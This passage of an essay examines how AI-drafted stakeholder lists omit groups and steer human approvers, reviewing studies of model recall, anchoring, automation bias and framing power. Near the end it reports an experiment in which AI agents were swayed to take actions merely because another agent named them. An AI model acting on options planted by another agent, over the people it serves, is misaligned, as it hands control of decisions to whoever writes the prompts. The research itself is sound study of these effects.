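A second test used 34 narrower roles, such as "chipmakers", and compared a single prompt covering all the roles with separate AI agents that each played one role and stated whether the policy materially affected it. The single prompt gave a higher F1 for all three models: 0.39 against 0.25 for GPT-3.5, 0.37 against 0.28 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.31 against 0.26 for Qwen2.5-72B. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own made almost no difference. The researchers think that a model judges better when it sees all the roles at once. This counts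 against asking simulated stakeholders one at a time whether they have a stake, though without recall figures we can't tell whether the agents overlooked their own stakes or claimed too many.

An older experiment comes closer to the officer's task, because the model had to name the stakeholders itself. Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, gave GPT-3.5 a NASA design brief for sending four people to the dwarf planet Ceres. They asked it for the stakeholders in 25 separate conversations and compared the answers with their own list of 12. On average the model found 6.76 of them, a recall of 0.56. It named about one plainly wrong stakeholder in every five attempts, but it also named nearly five per attempt that were too specific for an early plan, such as a particular NASA laboratory.

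The model named NASA's administration and its mission operations every time. It named the crew only about half the time, and often named the committee that selects astronauts instead of the astronauts. It consistently missed the US government, which would pay for the mission. It tended to leave out external systems such as communications networks and never named the operating environment, although the prompt allowed engineered systems and environmental factors as stakeholders.

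Asking again helps when a model lists a group only some of the time, but not when it never lists the group. If a model includes the crew half the time, five independent drafts will all omit it only about 3 per cent of the time, so an officer who merged five drafts would probably have the crew on the list. The operating environment would still be missing after merging all 25 drafts.

That result is weaker evidence about otters than it may seem. Engineers list space radiation because it can affect a mission, but it has no interests that a mission could harm. GPT-3.5 may have left it out because calling radiation a "stakeholder" is an odd use of the word. Ofsa and Topcu suspect that the model was reproducing the habits of human engineers, who often consider only people and organisations. They didn't examine the training data, so this is a guess.

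The models in both studies are well behind those of late 2026. A current model would be unlikely to leave out the people who fund NASA. But there seems to be no comparable test of current models, so how often they omit a group is unknown. The old scores are useful mainly for showing what to measure.

### The reference list may have the same gaps

The tests rely on experts for the right answers, a problem that better models won't solve. Ofsa and Topcu wrote their own reference list. For the 34 roles, the PolicyCast researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to extract the affected parties from analyses by law firms, think tanks, news outlets and others. If the experts overlooked a group, a model loses no points for overlooking it too.

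A model can even score lower for including the group. If the expert who wrote the reservoir's reference list had never heard of the pickers, the list would have seven groups, and Draft A would score an F1 of 0.77. Adding the pickers to Draft A would then count as a mistake and lower its score to 0.71. Fine-tuning a model on such lists would train it to leave the pickers out.

A reference list needn't come from experts alone. Researchers could use compensation claims, court cases and interviews to find out who was harmed by dams built decades ago, then ask a model to list the stakeholders based on the original plans. The model's training data might include the outcome, so lesser-known dams would make a fairer test. This would be slow and expensive, but it would catch some omissions that experts and models share.

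### How groups drop off the list

Some AI tools extract stakeholders from documents instead of relying on what a model learned in training. *AI-Driven Governance* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents one built with funding from the Association for Project Management. The researchers tried it on the public records of an Australian gas project, Britain's High Speed Two railway and California's high-speed line. A language model searches environmental assessments, board minutes, consultation reports and similar documents, then draws a network that connects stakeholders to events such as meetings and decisions. Users can trace each connection to a passage in the source document, which most chatbots don't allow.

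As with *Stakeholder Suite*, a group that no document mentions can't appear in the network. The tool can also filter a large network to show the best-connected stakeholders, which would remove a group that attended one meeting before a group that attended fifty.

Xue and colleagues included a check on engagement. Five researchers read the records and scored from 1 to 10 how much engagement each stakeholder needed on each issue. The team compared these scores with the number of stakeholders the tool found taking part. The comparison can reveal an issue on which a project consulted too few of the parties it knew about. But the researchers had identified those parties from the project's records, so a group missing from the records is missing from both the scores and the counts.

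Xue and colleagues acknowledge that official records may under-represent minority and marginalised communities. They expect the gap to be smaller in these three cases because the projects had to document opportunities for minority-owned businesses and targeted job programmes. That documentation would help to identify a minority-owned contractor, but would do little for a tenant who moved away before anyone took minutes. They suggest adding community reports and interviews, which would help more.

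Olson's argument suggests that the records will favour the twelve farmers, who have every reason to hire a lawyer and fill the file with letters, over 400,000 ratepayers who may not appear in it at all. *Reconsidering Requirements Engineering* (2025) warns that AI tools for setting priorities might favour stakeholders who supply more data, but does not measure whether they do. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* recommends desk research to find under-represented groups, but this works least well for people nobody has written about.

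Groups can also be left out after an AI model has named them. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) describe a method for anticipating the harms of biased AI systems. They asked GPT-4 to list the stakeholders in software that screens job applicants, and gave it a list for a bank's loan software as an example. The model returned thirteen roles, including applicants' families, existing employees, trade unions and society at large. Some of these closely followed the example, which included families and society, but the model added trade unions itself.

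The researchers kept four of the thirteen roles: applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. They wanted clarity and a manageable survey. Each role needed a separate scenario for each of five kinds of bias, so thirteen roles would have meant 65 scenarios for hiring alone instead of 20. They also excluded harms to society as a whole because these are diffuse and hard to trace to a particular design choice. The 251 students they surveyed then judged which harms each remaining stakeholder would face.

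These reasons are ordinary, since a small survey can't cover every group, but the omissions become a problem if somebody reuses the results. Tantalaki and colleagues suggest that recurring patterns in such results could help policymakers decide which groups to consult. Unions and families could not appear in those patterns, because no participant answered a question about them. They would appear to face no harm, although people had removed them for convenience. The AI model's list was more inclusive in this case. The researchers published its full list of thirteen in an appendix, which at least lets readers see which groups were removed.

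If many officials use the same model, they may also all omit the same group, even if the model makes fewer errors on average than they would. For example, a hundred authorities might be planning reservoirs, each with an officer who has a 30 per cent chance of forgetting seasonal workers. If the officers work independently, about thirty lists will omit the workers, and a union can cite the other seventy to argue for including them. If all the officers use a model that never lists seasonal workers, every list will omit them and none will look unusual. A model that reliably lists them would prevent the omission everywhere, and a developer who learns of a gap could fix it for all hundred authorities at once.

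Nobody seems to have measured this for stakeholder lists. The nearest evidence is about brainstorming. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, cite studies in which language models increased the number of ideas but often made them less varied and less original. Ofsa and Topcu's results are mixed because GPT-3.5's lists varied a lot between attempts but always had one gap in common. Those results come from one model working on one problem, and different officials would word their requests differently.

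Zhou and colleagues try to widen the list by having the model add to it repeatedly. Their software starts with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. It prompts the model, in each role, to name others whom the system significantly affects or who have influence over the system. It adds the answers, merges roles with similar descriptions, and repeats the prompt for the new roles until nothing new appears or it reaches a set limit. In the full method, the simulated stakeholders then discuss risks. The resulting risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than those from a single model. In a test with young chatbot users, teams that started from the software's risks identified more risks than teams that started from a list written by AI practitioners.

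The gain is encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues scored the risks, not the list of stakeholders, so it is unclear how many overlooked groups the snowballing found. The merging step could also do harm if the similarity threshold is too loose, for example by folding "seasonal farm workers" into "farmers", whose interests in the reservoir are quite different.

### People omit groups too

Defenders of AI drafts can fairly reply that human lists have gaps too. *Evaluating recognition and recall formats of social network surveys in physics education* (2025) reviews research in which people named fewer of their contacts from memory than they recognised on a list, in some cases less than 20 per cent. Working out whom a dam affects is a different task from remembering acquaintances. But an officer working from memory probably also forgets groups that a prompt would bring to mind, so even a mediocre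 AI list could help as a reminder.

Written guidance often doesn't help developers identify stakeholders. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examined AI ethics toolkits that companies and others publish for developers. It gives three examples, two from Microsoft and one from Google, that refer to people outside the company in broad terms such as "marginalized populations" or "everyone". None of the three explains how to identify specific stakeholders or engage with them afterwards.

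Colleagues can help identify stakeholders, but they tend to know the same people. *Stakeholder-driven research in the European Climate and Energy Modelling Forum* (2024) describes how the organisers of a workshop series recruited participants. They brainstormed names with their project partners, asked invitees to suggest others, and posted questionnaires on LinkedIn and X. They note that starting from partners' suggestions can skew the list, and recommend setting diversity criteria in advance.

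The best evidence that professionals miss important stakeholders comes from software engineering. Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein (2010) tested a method called *StakeNet* on a project to build a system for 30,000 users. They asked known stakeholders to recommend other people and roles, turned the recommendations into a network, and estimated each person's importance from their position in it. Using data from 68 stakeholders, the method identified a high proportion of the project's stakeholders. It also uncovered a critical role that the project had overlooked, whose omission had significantly affected the project's success. In *StakeRare*, Lim and Finkelstein (2012) extended the approach to finding out what stakeholders need, by adding the kind of software that recommends films based on other people's ratings.

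This shows that a human-made list can have a serious gap and that asking around can fill it. It doesn't show that an AI model would have filled it, because the recommendations in *StakeNet* came from people. The overlooked role also mattered to the project's success. The pickers' absence might cause a project no trouble, and a group like that could stay off the list much longer without anyone investigating why. People in one organisation can also usually name one another, whereas a ratepayer in the city may not know that the valley has orchards.

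The evidence therefore doesn't show whether AI lists are better or worse than human ones. PolicyCast and the Ceres experiment scored models against reference lists without asking officials to do the same task under the same conditions, and *StakeNet* compared human referrals with a human plan. A useful trial would give the same project to officers working alone, a current model working alone, and officers who write their own list before seeing the model's. The last group would show whether the model adds names that officers forget, and writing their own list first would avoid the risk that they stop looking once they see a finished one.

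In the valley, real referrals have an advantage over simulated ones because the farmers who would lose their orchards know who picks the fruit, when the pickers arrive and where they park their caravans. A model playing a farmer might also mention seasonal workers, since fruit farms commonly employ them, but it couldn't give the officer a phone number as a real farmer could.

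## How an AI draft steers the people who approve it

Suppose an AI model wrote Draft A, the list from the scoring example that names the water company, both groups of farmers, the villagers, the ratepayers and a national newspaper. The planning officer has to approve it. The officer can still add the fruit pickers, the future residents and the otters, and might have thought of some of them without the draft. Whether the officer adds them now depends partly on how people read a list that already looks finished.

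### Anchoring, automation bias and unseen gaps

People often use "anchoring" for everything a draft does to its reader. It helps to separate three effects, because they call for different remedies.

Anchoring is the tendency for a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it, even when the suggestion is worthless. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. An officer who starts from an AI draft listing six stakeholder groups might similarly come to feel that eight is thorough and twenty excessive.

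Automation bias is over-reliance on advice because it comes from a machine. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that this bias grows when an algorithm has performed well in the past. But people who see an algorithm make a mistake may avoid it afterwards, even if it outperforms humans overall.

Insensitivity to omissions is a failure to allow for what a list leaves out. It can occur even when a colleague wrote the list or the reader distrusts it. Telling the officer that a colleague wrote Draft A should therefore remove the automation bias but not the other two effects. A warning that AI models make mistakes has the same limit, because a suspicious officer still has to think of the pickers.

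### Why gaps are harder to see than mistakes

If Draft A wrongly included an airport in the next region, the officer would notice it and wonder what it had to do with a reservoir. But nothing in Draft A would prompt the officer to ask who picks the fruit. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a citation that an AI tool invented, but to find a precedent that the tool missed, the lawyer has to redo the research. The paper concludes that reviewing the output cannot discharge the lawyer's duty "even in principle". That seems right for a reader who knows only what is on the page. A lawyer who already knew the precedent would notice at once that it was missing, as an officer who grew up in the valley might notice that the pickers were missing.

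People restore some omissions when they have something to compare the draft with. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who edited AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. In a clip from the film *Tangled*, one participant noticed that the draft left out a woman hiding behind a clothes hanger and added that detail. The same participant kept calling Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did, so the draft's wording influenced even someone who had caught an omission. The participant could check the draft against the clip, but the officer has no comparable record of everyone the reservoir would affect.

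There is some evidence from doctors that people are not always worse at finding omissions than errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers planted errors in clinical notes, and the doctors who reviewed the notes caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This may be because doctors expect a note to cover certain things, such as allergies and medication, and notice when one is missing. An authority could also give stakeholder lists standard headings. "People who work here but live elsewhere" would be a useful one, but someone would have to think of it first.

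### The car that would not start

The best-known evidence that people overlook omissions comes from a 1978 experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The three researchers showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree gave six reasons why a car might fail to start: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief. A seventh category covered "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category.

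Two more groups of students saw trees without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief. Students with the full tree put 39.0 per cent of failures under those three branches and 7.8 per cent under "all other problems". If the students with the shortened trees had allowed for the missing branches, they would have put about 46.8 per cent under "all other problems", but they put 14.0 per cent there.

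The table also shows the results for the other pruned tree and for a group of professional mechanics. The last column shows how much of the missing branches' share people moved to "all other problems".

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Missing share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
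| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that people could still see. In the first row, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent, although the students had learned nothing new about batteries. In a second study, people shown a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An officer reading Draft A might make both mistakes, treating the farmers' losses as most of the harm and underestimating the reservoir's total harm.

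The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. But the last column shows that they moved more than twice as much of the missing share as students who saw the same tree. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were so few mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still failed to adjust fully. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo had found the bias among managers in the hospitality industry.

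The officer might do worse than the students, or better. The experiment's instructions warned that the main categories probably did not cover everything, and the tree had a category for whatever they missed. Most stakeholder lists have neither a warning nor a catch-all category. On the other hand, the students only had to estimate percentages, and many might have thought of the ignition if somebody had asked them directly what else could stop a car from starting.

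### Why people underestimate "all other problems"

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree. People may judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind (availability), and they think less readily of causes whose branch is missing. The categories may be ambiguous, so someone files a faulty starter motor under "battery". Or people may find the tree credible and assume that it includes every important cause. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, separately recorded which causes people could think of, and identified availability as the broad cause.

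All three explanations could apply to the reservoir. The officer might not think of the pickers, might assume that "farmers" covers them, or might reason that a good model would have listed them if they mattered. That last inference can be sensible if the model rarely misses anyone, because a group's absence from its list is then some evidence that the group has no stake. But the officer would need to know how often the model misses groups, and nobody has measured that for current models.

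Asking people to think of unlisted causes can backfire by making them believe that few exist. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to produce more causes gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. They found the longer task harder and took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. People who knew little about the subject relied on this feeling of difficulty, while people who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. So an officer new to the valley who is asked to name ten missing groups, and gets stuck after three, might conclude that the draft was nearly complete. Asking for two or three would carry less of that risk.

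### What 2,784 reviewers did with AI suggestions

The fault trees had nothing to do with AI, but Beck and colleagues ran a large experiment on automation bias in which 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure described as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored people on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

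Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As the researchers had predicted, they accepted more of the wrong suggestions, because agreeing took less work than disagreeing. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the other half, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. That trade would be a bad one for an authority, because missing a group does more harm than raising a needless query. An approval form that makes officers write a paragraph about each group they add, but nothing about the groups they accept, creates the same incentive to agree.

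The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no clear difference to how people treated later suggestions, which counts against the idea that a few early impressions fix someone's trust in an AI tool. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either, although the amount may have been too small to matter.

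Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Those who were sceptical of AI and automation caught more of the errors, while those who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, which only 1,230 of the participants took. The result is a correlation, so telling enthusiasts to be sceptical may not make them more careful. But it suggests that an authority should be cautious about choosing the officer keenest on AI as the approver.

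People caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Even those errors involved a wrong figure that was on the screen. The experiment did not test omissions, and because everyone saw AI suggestions, it cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

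### Whether AI ideas crowd out people's own

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that is closer to the officer's task, because participants had to build a list. Four policy experts read interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics they found. Two worked unaided, and the other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and interviews it had already labelled.

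The unaided pair produced 27 topics and the aided pair 12. The aided experts mostly merged or removed the AI's topics instead of adding their own. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20. The AI's list had missed five of these, which the unaided pair had considered important. Choi and colleagues suggest that the missing topics were rare, and either subtle or dependent on context. This explanation fits transport, which had a coverage of under 2 per cent in the first set of interviews, but hardly fits civil society advocacy, which had over 16 per cent.

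Each side had only two people, so one thorough expert could account for much of the difference. A shorter list can also be better, and the experts cut the unaided pair's list when they made the final version. Still, they could recover the five missing topics because one pair had worked without the AI's list. If all four had started from it, the final list might have left out civil society advocacy, and nobody would have had a reason to notice the gap.

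In a second task, the same experts assigned the agreed topics to paragraphs of other interviews, sometimes with the AI's labels in front of them. They worked more than twice as fast with the labels, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. They also agreed with the AI more. The AI had also chosen 58 per cent of the labels they assigned unaided, and 80 per cent of those they assigned after seeing its choices. Choi and colleagues interpret the rise as anchoring, though some of the AI's labels may have alerted the experts to topics they would otherwise have missed.

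In a larger study, *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 participants came up with supporting ideas for a piece of writing. Half used a language model from the start, and half thought alone first. Those who started with the model averaged 3.9 ideas, against 5.6 for the others, but a gap of that size could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.063). There was clearer evidence that their ideas were more similar to the model's, with a similarity score of 0.90 against 0.65. The ideas within each group were about equally diverse.

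There is better evidence that seeing AI ideas first makes people's ideas more like the AI's than that it makes people produce fewer ideas. For a stakeholder list, the resemblance is the bigger worry, because a human approver is useful mainly for adding names the model would not have produced. An officer who adds four groups of the kind the model already listed has not helped the pickers.

### Asking people for reasons

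Having to explain each decision might make people less quick to accept AI suggestions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this on students who had written short proposals for a data analysis. The researchers had GPT-4.1 suggest eight revisions to each student and make four of them flawed, for example by citing an invented theory with fictitious references. They randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to do the same and write a brief reason each time.

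Students who gave reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent among students who gave none. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86 against 81 per cent), though that difference could be due to chance. This means they had become better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, rather than simply rejecting more of both.

Other results were weaker. About 16 per cent of the students who gave reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, roughly half the rate among those who only made choices, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). In a third group, which could accept everything at once, 32 per cent did so, compared with 31 per cent of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, so the extra clicks alone seem to have had no effect. Every student had seen a note that AI-generated content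 can include mistakes.

Many students gave thin reasons. Students approved flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", and some pasted the same phrase into every box. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned a factual problem. More rejected it because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant, which would have been a poor reason to reject a real theory. Tao and colleagues point out that writing reasons takes time, so the extra time may have helped more than the reasons did.

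A requirement like this would probably help the officer question the newspaper in Draft A. It would do much less for the pickers, because nobody can write a reason for accepting or rejecting a name that isn't there. All the flaws the students caught were in suggestions on the screen.

### Comparing approval routines

None of these experiments tested people approving a stakeholder list, so applying the results to the officer is an inference. Many of the participants were students or online workers with little to lose from a mistake. An officer might be more careful because the council or a court could question the decision, but might also be rushed, with thirty other documents to sign that week. With those reservations, the evidence favours some routines over others.

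The officer could write their own list before opening the AI's draft, then combine the two. This should protect against anchoring, and it preserves names the model would not have suggested. It takes perhaps half an hour, and the officer still benefits from the model's reminders. Names could still be lost when the lists are merged, since the aided experts in *The LLM Effect* edited mostly by cutting. A sensible rule would be to keep every name from both lists unless the officer writes down a reason to remove it. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that written reasons can do some good for names already on the page.

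If the officer starts from the AI's draft and explains each entry, the authority gets a list with fewer pointless names but much the same gaps. The form could instead ask why the officer believes the list is complete. Nobody seems to have tested that question, and the students' answers suggest that many officers would write "looks complete". A more specific question, such as who is in the valley only at harvest time, would work better, but somebody must already suspect the answer to think of asking it.

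**A second reviewer who has not seen the draft.** A colleague who writes a separate list is more likely to catch an omission than one who adds a second signature. In the earlier example, each officer had a 30 per cent chance of forgetting seasonal workers. If two officers worked independently, both would forget them only 9 per cent of the time. Two officers who share an office and have never visited the orchards are not fully independent, so the true figure would be higher. If both start from the same AI draft, their agreement is even weaker evidence that the list is complete. Beck and colleagues warn that high agreement among people who saw the same suggestions can make the results look better than they are.

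AI models that review a finished draft are especially likely to miss omissions, which is a drawback of using another model as the second reviewer, even though it would be cheaper. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had three versions of Qwen2.5 review draft answer keys for 240 vocabulary items. Some keys contained two wrong entries, some lacked two correct ones, and some were already right.

| AI reviewer | Wrong entries caught | Missing entries restored | Needless additions per correct key |
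|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more entries mainly because it suggested so many. The paper treats this as trading one kind of error for another, which is fair when scoring against an answer key. Recall matters more for a stakeholder list, so an officer might gladly accept that trade. The models tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

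Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in AI reviewers of clinical notes, and a partial fix. They removed, added or altered a fact in accurate notes, then checked whether the reviewer scored the damaged note below the original. Guessing would be right half the time. Eight reviewer designs were right 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent when one had been removed. Rewording the instructions or taking votes among several answers did not make the reviewers usable. They improved when they first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the complete ones.

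That method is the automated equivalent of writing one's own list first, but it needs a transcript. For the reservoir, the closest substitute would be the project file, which probably doesn't mention the pickers either.

An authority can choose a routine by testing its own officers instead of relying on experiments about cars and carbon figures. Beck and colleagues suggest planting errors throughout a review task to see whether people detect them, and the same could work here. The authority could take a draft for a past project, delete a group that everyone now agrees had a stake, send the draft out, and count how many officers put the group back under each routine.

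## Power over how the decision is framed

All of these approval routines start from the question on the officer's form. Suppose the officer must list the stakeholders in "the siting of the new reservoir". The officer could write a separate list, question every entry and consult a colleague, and still overlook people with a stake in meeting the region's needs some other way. Whoever worded the form has already shaped the list through framing power, which is the ability to shape an outcome by fixing the question, the options and the parties before deliberation starts.

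Persuasion differs from framing because it is aimed at people who are already considering an option. If the water company tells the villagers that the dam will keep the river flowing in August, they can ask for the figures and disagree. If the villagers lose a vote on the licence, they know what they lost and can campaign to reverse it. People whom the question leaves out have no argument to dispute or vote to reverse, and they may not know that anybody made a choice.

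### Issues that never reach the agenda

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave the classic account of this kind of power in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They were criticising Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, which judged who ran the city by who got their way on important decisions. They argued that people can also exercise power by upholding values and procedures that keep an issue out of public debate. When they succeed, there is no decision for a researcher to study. Dahl took the fact that a citizens' commission had never vetoed the mayor's proposals as a sign that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz thought it might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to.

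*Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) calls this "nondecision-making". One of its examples comes from a study of a small American town whose school administrators had serious grievances. The administrators knew that rural values prevailed there, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. So they didn't raise their grievances, and nobody had to reject them.

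On the same article's strict definition, one party has power over another only if they disagree and the other gives way for fear of a penalty. Influence changes what people do without a threat. Manipulation gets people to comply without recognising where the demand came from or exactly what it was. An AI model that drafts a stakeholder list therefore has no power over the officer, because it makes no threat. Its effect may look like manipulation if the officer doesn't notice that the draft has narrowed the decision, but manipulation involves trying to disguise the demand, which the model need not be doing.

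Nondecision-making fits better because it can happen without anyone planning it. Bachrach and Baratz thought that a group could dominate a town without knowing it, because nobody had seriously challenged its position. We can therefore ask what an AI draft keeps off the agenda without first settling whether the AI has aims of its own.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions mixes up covert control with bias that nobody directs. The difference matters for AI drafts. If a supplier secretly instructs a model never to mention desalination, the authority could forbid this in the contract. If the model omits desalination because its training documents are mostly about dams, there is no instruction to forbid, and the authority would have to find the gap by testing. Both models could produce the same list. Debnam also thought that studying ordinary decisions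 could reveal everything the concept was meant to explain. That may be true of the officer's form if somebody held a meeting about its wording and kept the minutes.

### Three questions and three lists

The question determines the options, and, as Goodin pointed out, who is affected depends on the options. Suppose the officer uses Arrhenius's test and lists a group whenever one option would be better for it than another. Suppose also that the next valley is sheep pasture with no orchards, and that a reservoir would cost the same in either valley.

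| Group | Where should we build the reservoir? | Should we build it in this valley? | How should the region secure its water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This valley's farmers, villagers, pickers and wildlife | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The next valley's farmers, villagers and wildlife | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ratepayers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future residents who could face a shortage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fishing villages near a desalination plant | No | No | Yes |
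| Households that would get water meters | No | No | Yes |

If the question is where to build, ratepayers aren't counted as stakeholders, because they pay £4 a year whatever the answer. The question also leaves no room to argue against building at all. And it makes rivals of the two valleys' farmers, who might otherwise have joined forces to demand that the company fix its leaks first.

Asking whether to build in this valley makes refusal an option again, so ratepayers and future residents count as stakeholders again. But the question leaves out people in the next valley, where the company might apply to build if the authority turns it down here.

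The broadest question brings in everyone in the table, but it isn't necessarily the fairest. The pickers would be one group among dozens, and the decision could take years. An opponent of the dam might prefer that question for the delay alone. The law may also limit the authority to deciding the application in front of it. In that case the officer is right to ask the narrower question, because somebody else has already made the wider choice. A narrow question is more suspect when the authority was free to ask a wider one and didn't explain why it hadn't.

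An AI model given the first wording will probably return the first list, because the officer asked for it. A more helpful model might add that the question assumes a reservoir. This would help the officer, but a model that chooses which assumptions to challenge is also framing the decision.

### When leaving people out wrongs them

Bachrach and Baratz explained how issues stay off the agenda, and the philosopher Nancy Fraser offers an account of when excluding people is unjust. In *Re-framing Justice in a Globalizing World* (2005), she observed that arguments about justice had long concerned what fellow citizens owed one another, while hardly anyone asked whether fellow citizens were the right group to consider. Globalisation reopened that question because foreign investors, global markets and other countries' decisions now shape people's lives.

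For Fraser, justice requires arrangements that let everyone take part in social life as peers. If the authority invites the fruit pickers to a hearing but holds it on a weekday morning during the harvest, it includes them on unequal terms, which Fraser calls "ordinary-political misrepresentation". If it wrongly leaves them out of the people entitled to make claims at all, they suffer "misframing". She considers misframing a deeper wrong because it blocks every other claim they might make, whether about wages, respect or voting rules, so any help officials gave them would be charity.

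Fraser was writing about the boundaries of political communities, and being left off one consultation list is usually a smaller wrong. A picker who is left off might still be able to go to court or find a sympathetic councillor. But Fraser adds that people can suffer misframing even if they have full rights elsewhere, when those rights don't cover the decision at hand. A picker who votes in Romania can't use that vote to save an orchard in the valley.

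Fraser also describes "meta-political misrepresentation", in which states and elites monopolise the decision about who counts and give the people it may harm no forum in which to dispute it. An authority could face this criticism if it leaves its stakeholder lists to an AI model and an approver. She thinks that as more people demand a say in who counts, the question comes to look political instead of technical, and anyone who wants to leave it to experts has to justify doing so. A supplier who proves that its model omits fewer people than officials do has provided part of that justification, but a picker whom the model still omits has nowhere to object.

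Fraser hoped for new democratic forums and mentioned the World Social Forum, an international gathering of activists, as an early example. Such forums still face Whelan's regress, since somebody has to decide who attends. An authority also can't convene a forum for every list of stakeholders. It could more easily hear objections from anyone who claims to have been left out, which doesn't require a complete list in advance.

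### Naming an option to AI agents

An experiment in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* compared naming an option with arguing for it. The researchers took 121 cases in which one AI agent had accepted another's proposal, covering 47 proposals and 11 recipients, all running on DeepSeek-V3. They restarted each recipient several times from the same state and changed one part of its prompt. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the recipient took the proposed action, without being shown which prompt the recipient had received.

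Recipients took the action in 5.8 per cent of cases when the prompt contained no proposal, and a repeat run gave the same figure. They took it in 35.5 per cent of cases when the prompt included the proposer's full persuasive pitch, and in 40.5 per cent when it only named the action as an available option. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the pitch's advantage over naming the action alone runs from minus 12.8 to plus 2.5 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance, and the arguments added little if anything.

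The same researchers also simulated a debate on the 2022 American controls on chip exports. In three runs of ten rounds each, agents lobbied one another more than a thousand times in total, but no agent changed its declared position.

The replay has limits even as evidence about AI agents. It used only proposals that the recipient had already accepted, so the rates would probably be lower for proposals in general. The researchers also named one action at a time instead of listing several. A language model could take a lone option in its prompt as a hint about what to do, rather than simply becoming aware of it.

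No people took part in the replay, so it can't show how much naming an option would sway a planning officer. An officer remembers last year's plans, talks to colleagues, and may know of alternatives that nobody has mentioned. Officers also have to defend their decisions afterwards, which could lead them to give reasons more weight. The fault-tree experiments are better evidence about people, although the students in them didn't have to choose an action.

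The result matters more directly for systems such as KITA AI, in which AI agents do the deliberating. If other models behave like DeepSeek-V3, whoever writes the options into the agents' prompts could affect the outcome more than the agent with the best arguments.

### Developer, deployer or prompt writer

The company that trained the model, the organisation that deploys it and the person who writes the prompt can all shape an AI-drafted list of stakeholders. In *Stakeholders in the AI Era*, Pirozzi (2026) calls this a "chain of delegation". Designers build their objectives into the system, the training data carry the biases of the people who train it, and users add their intentions through prompts and settings.

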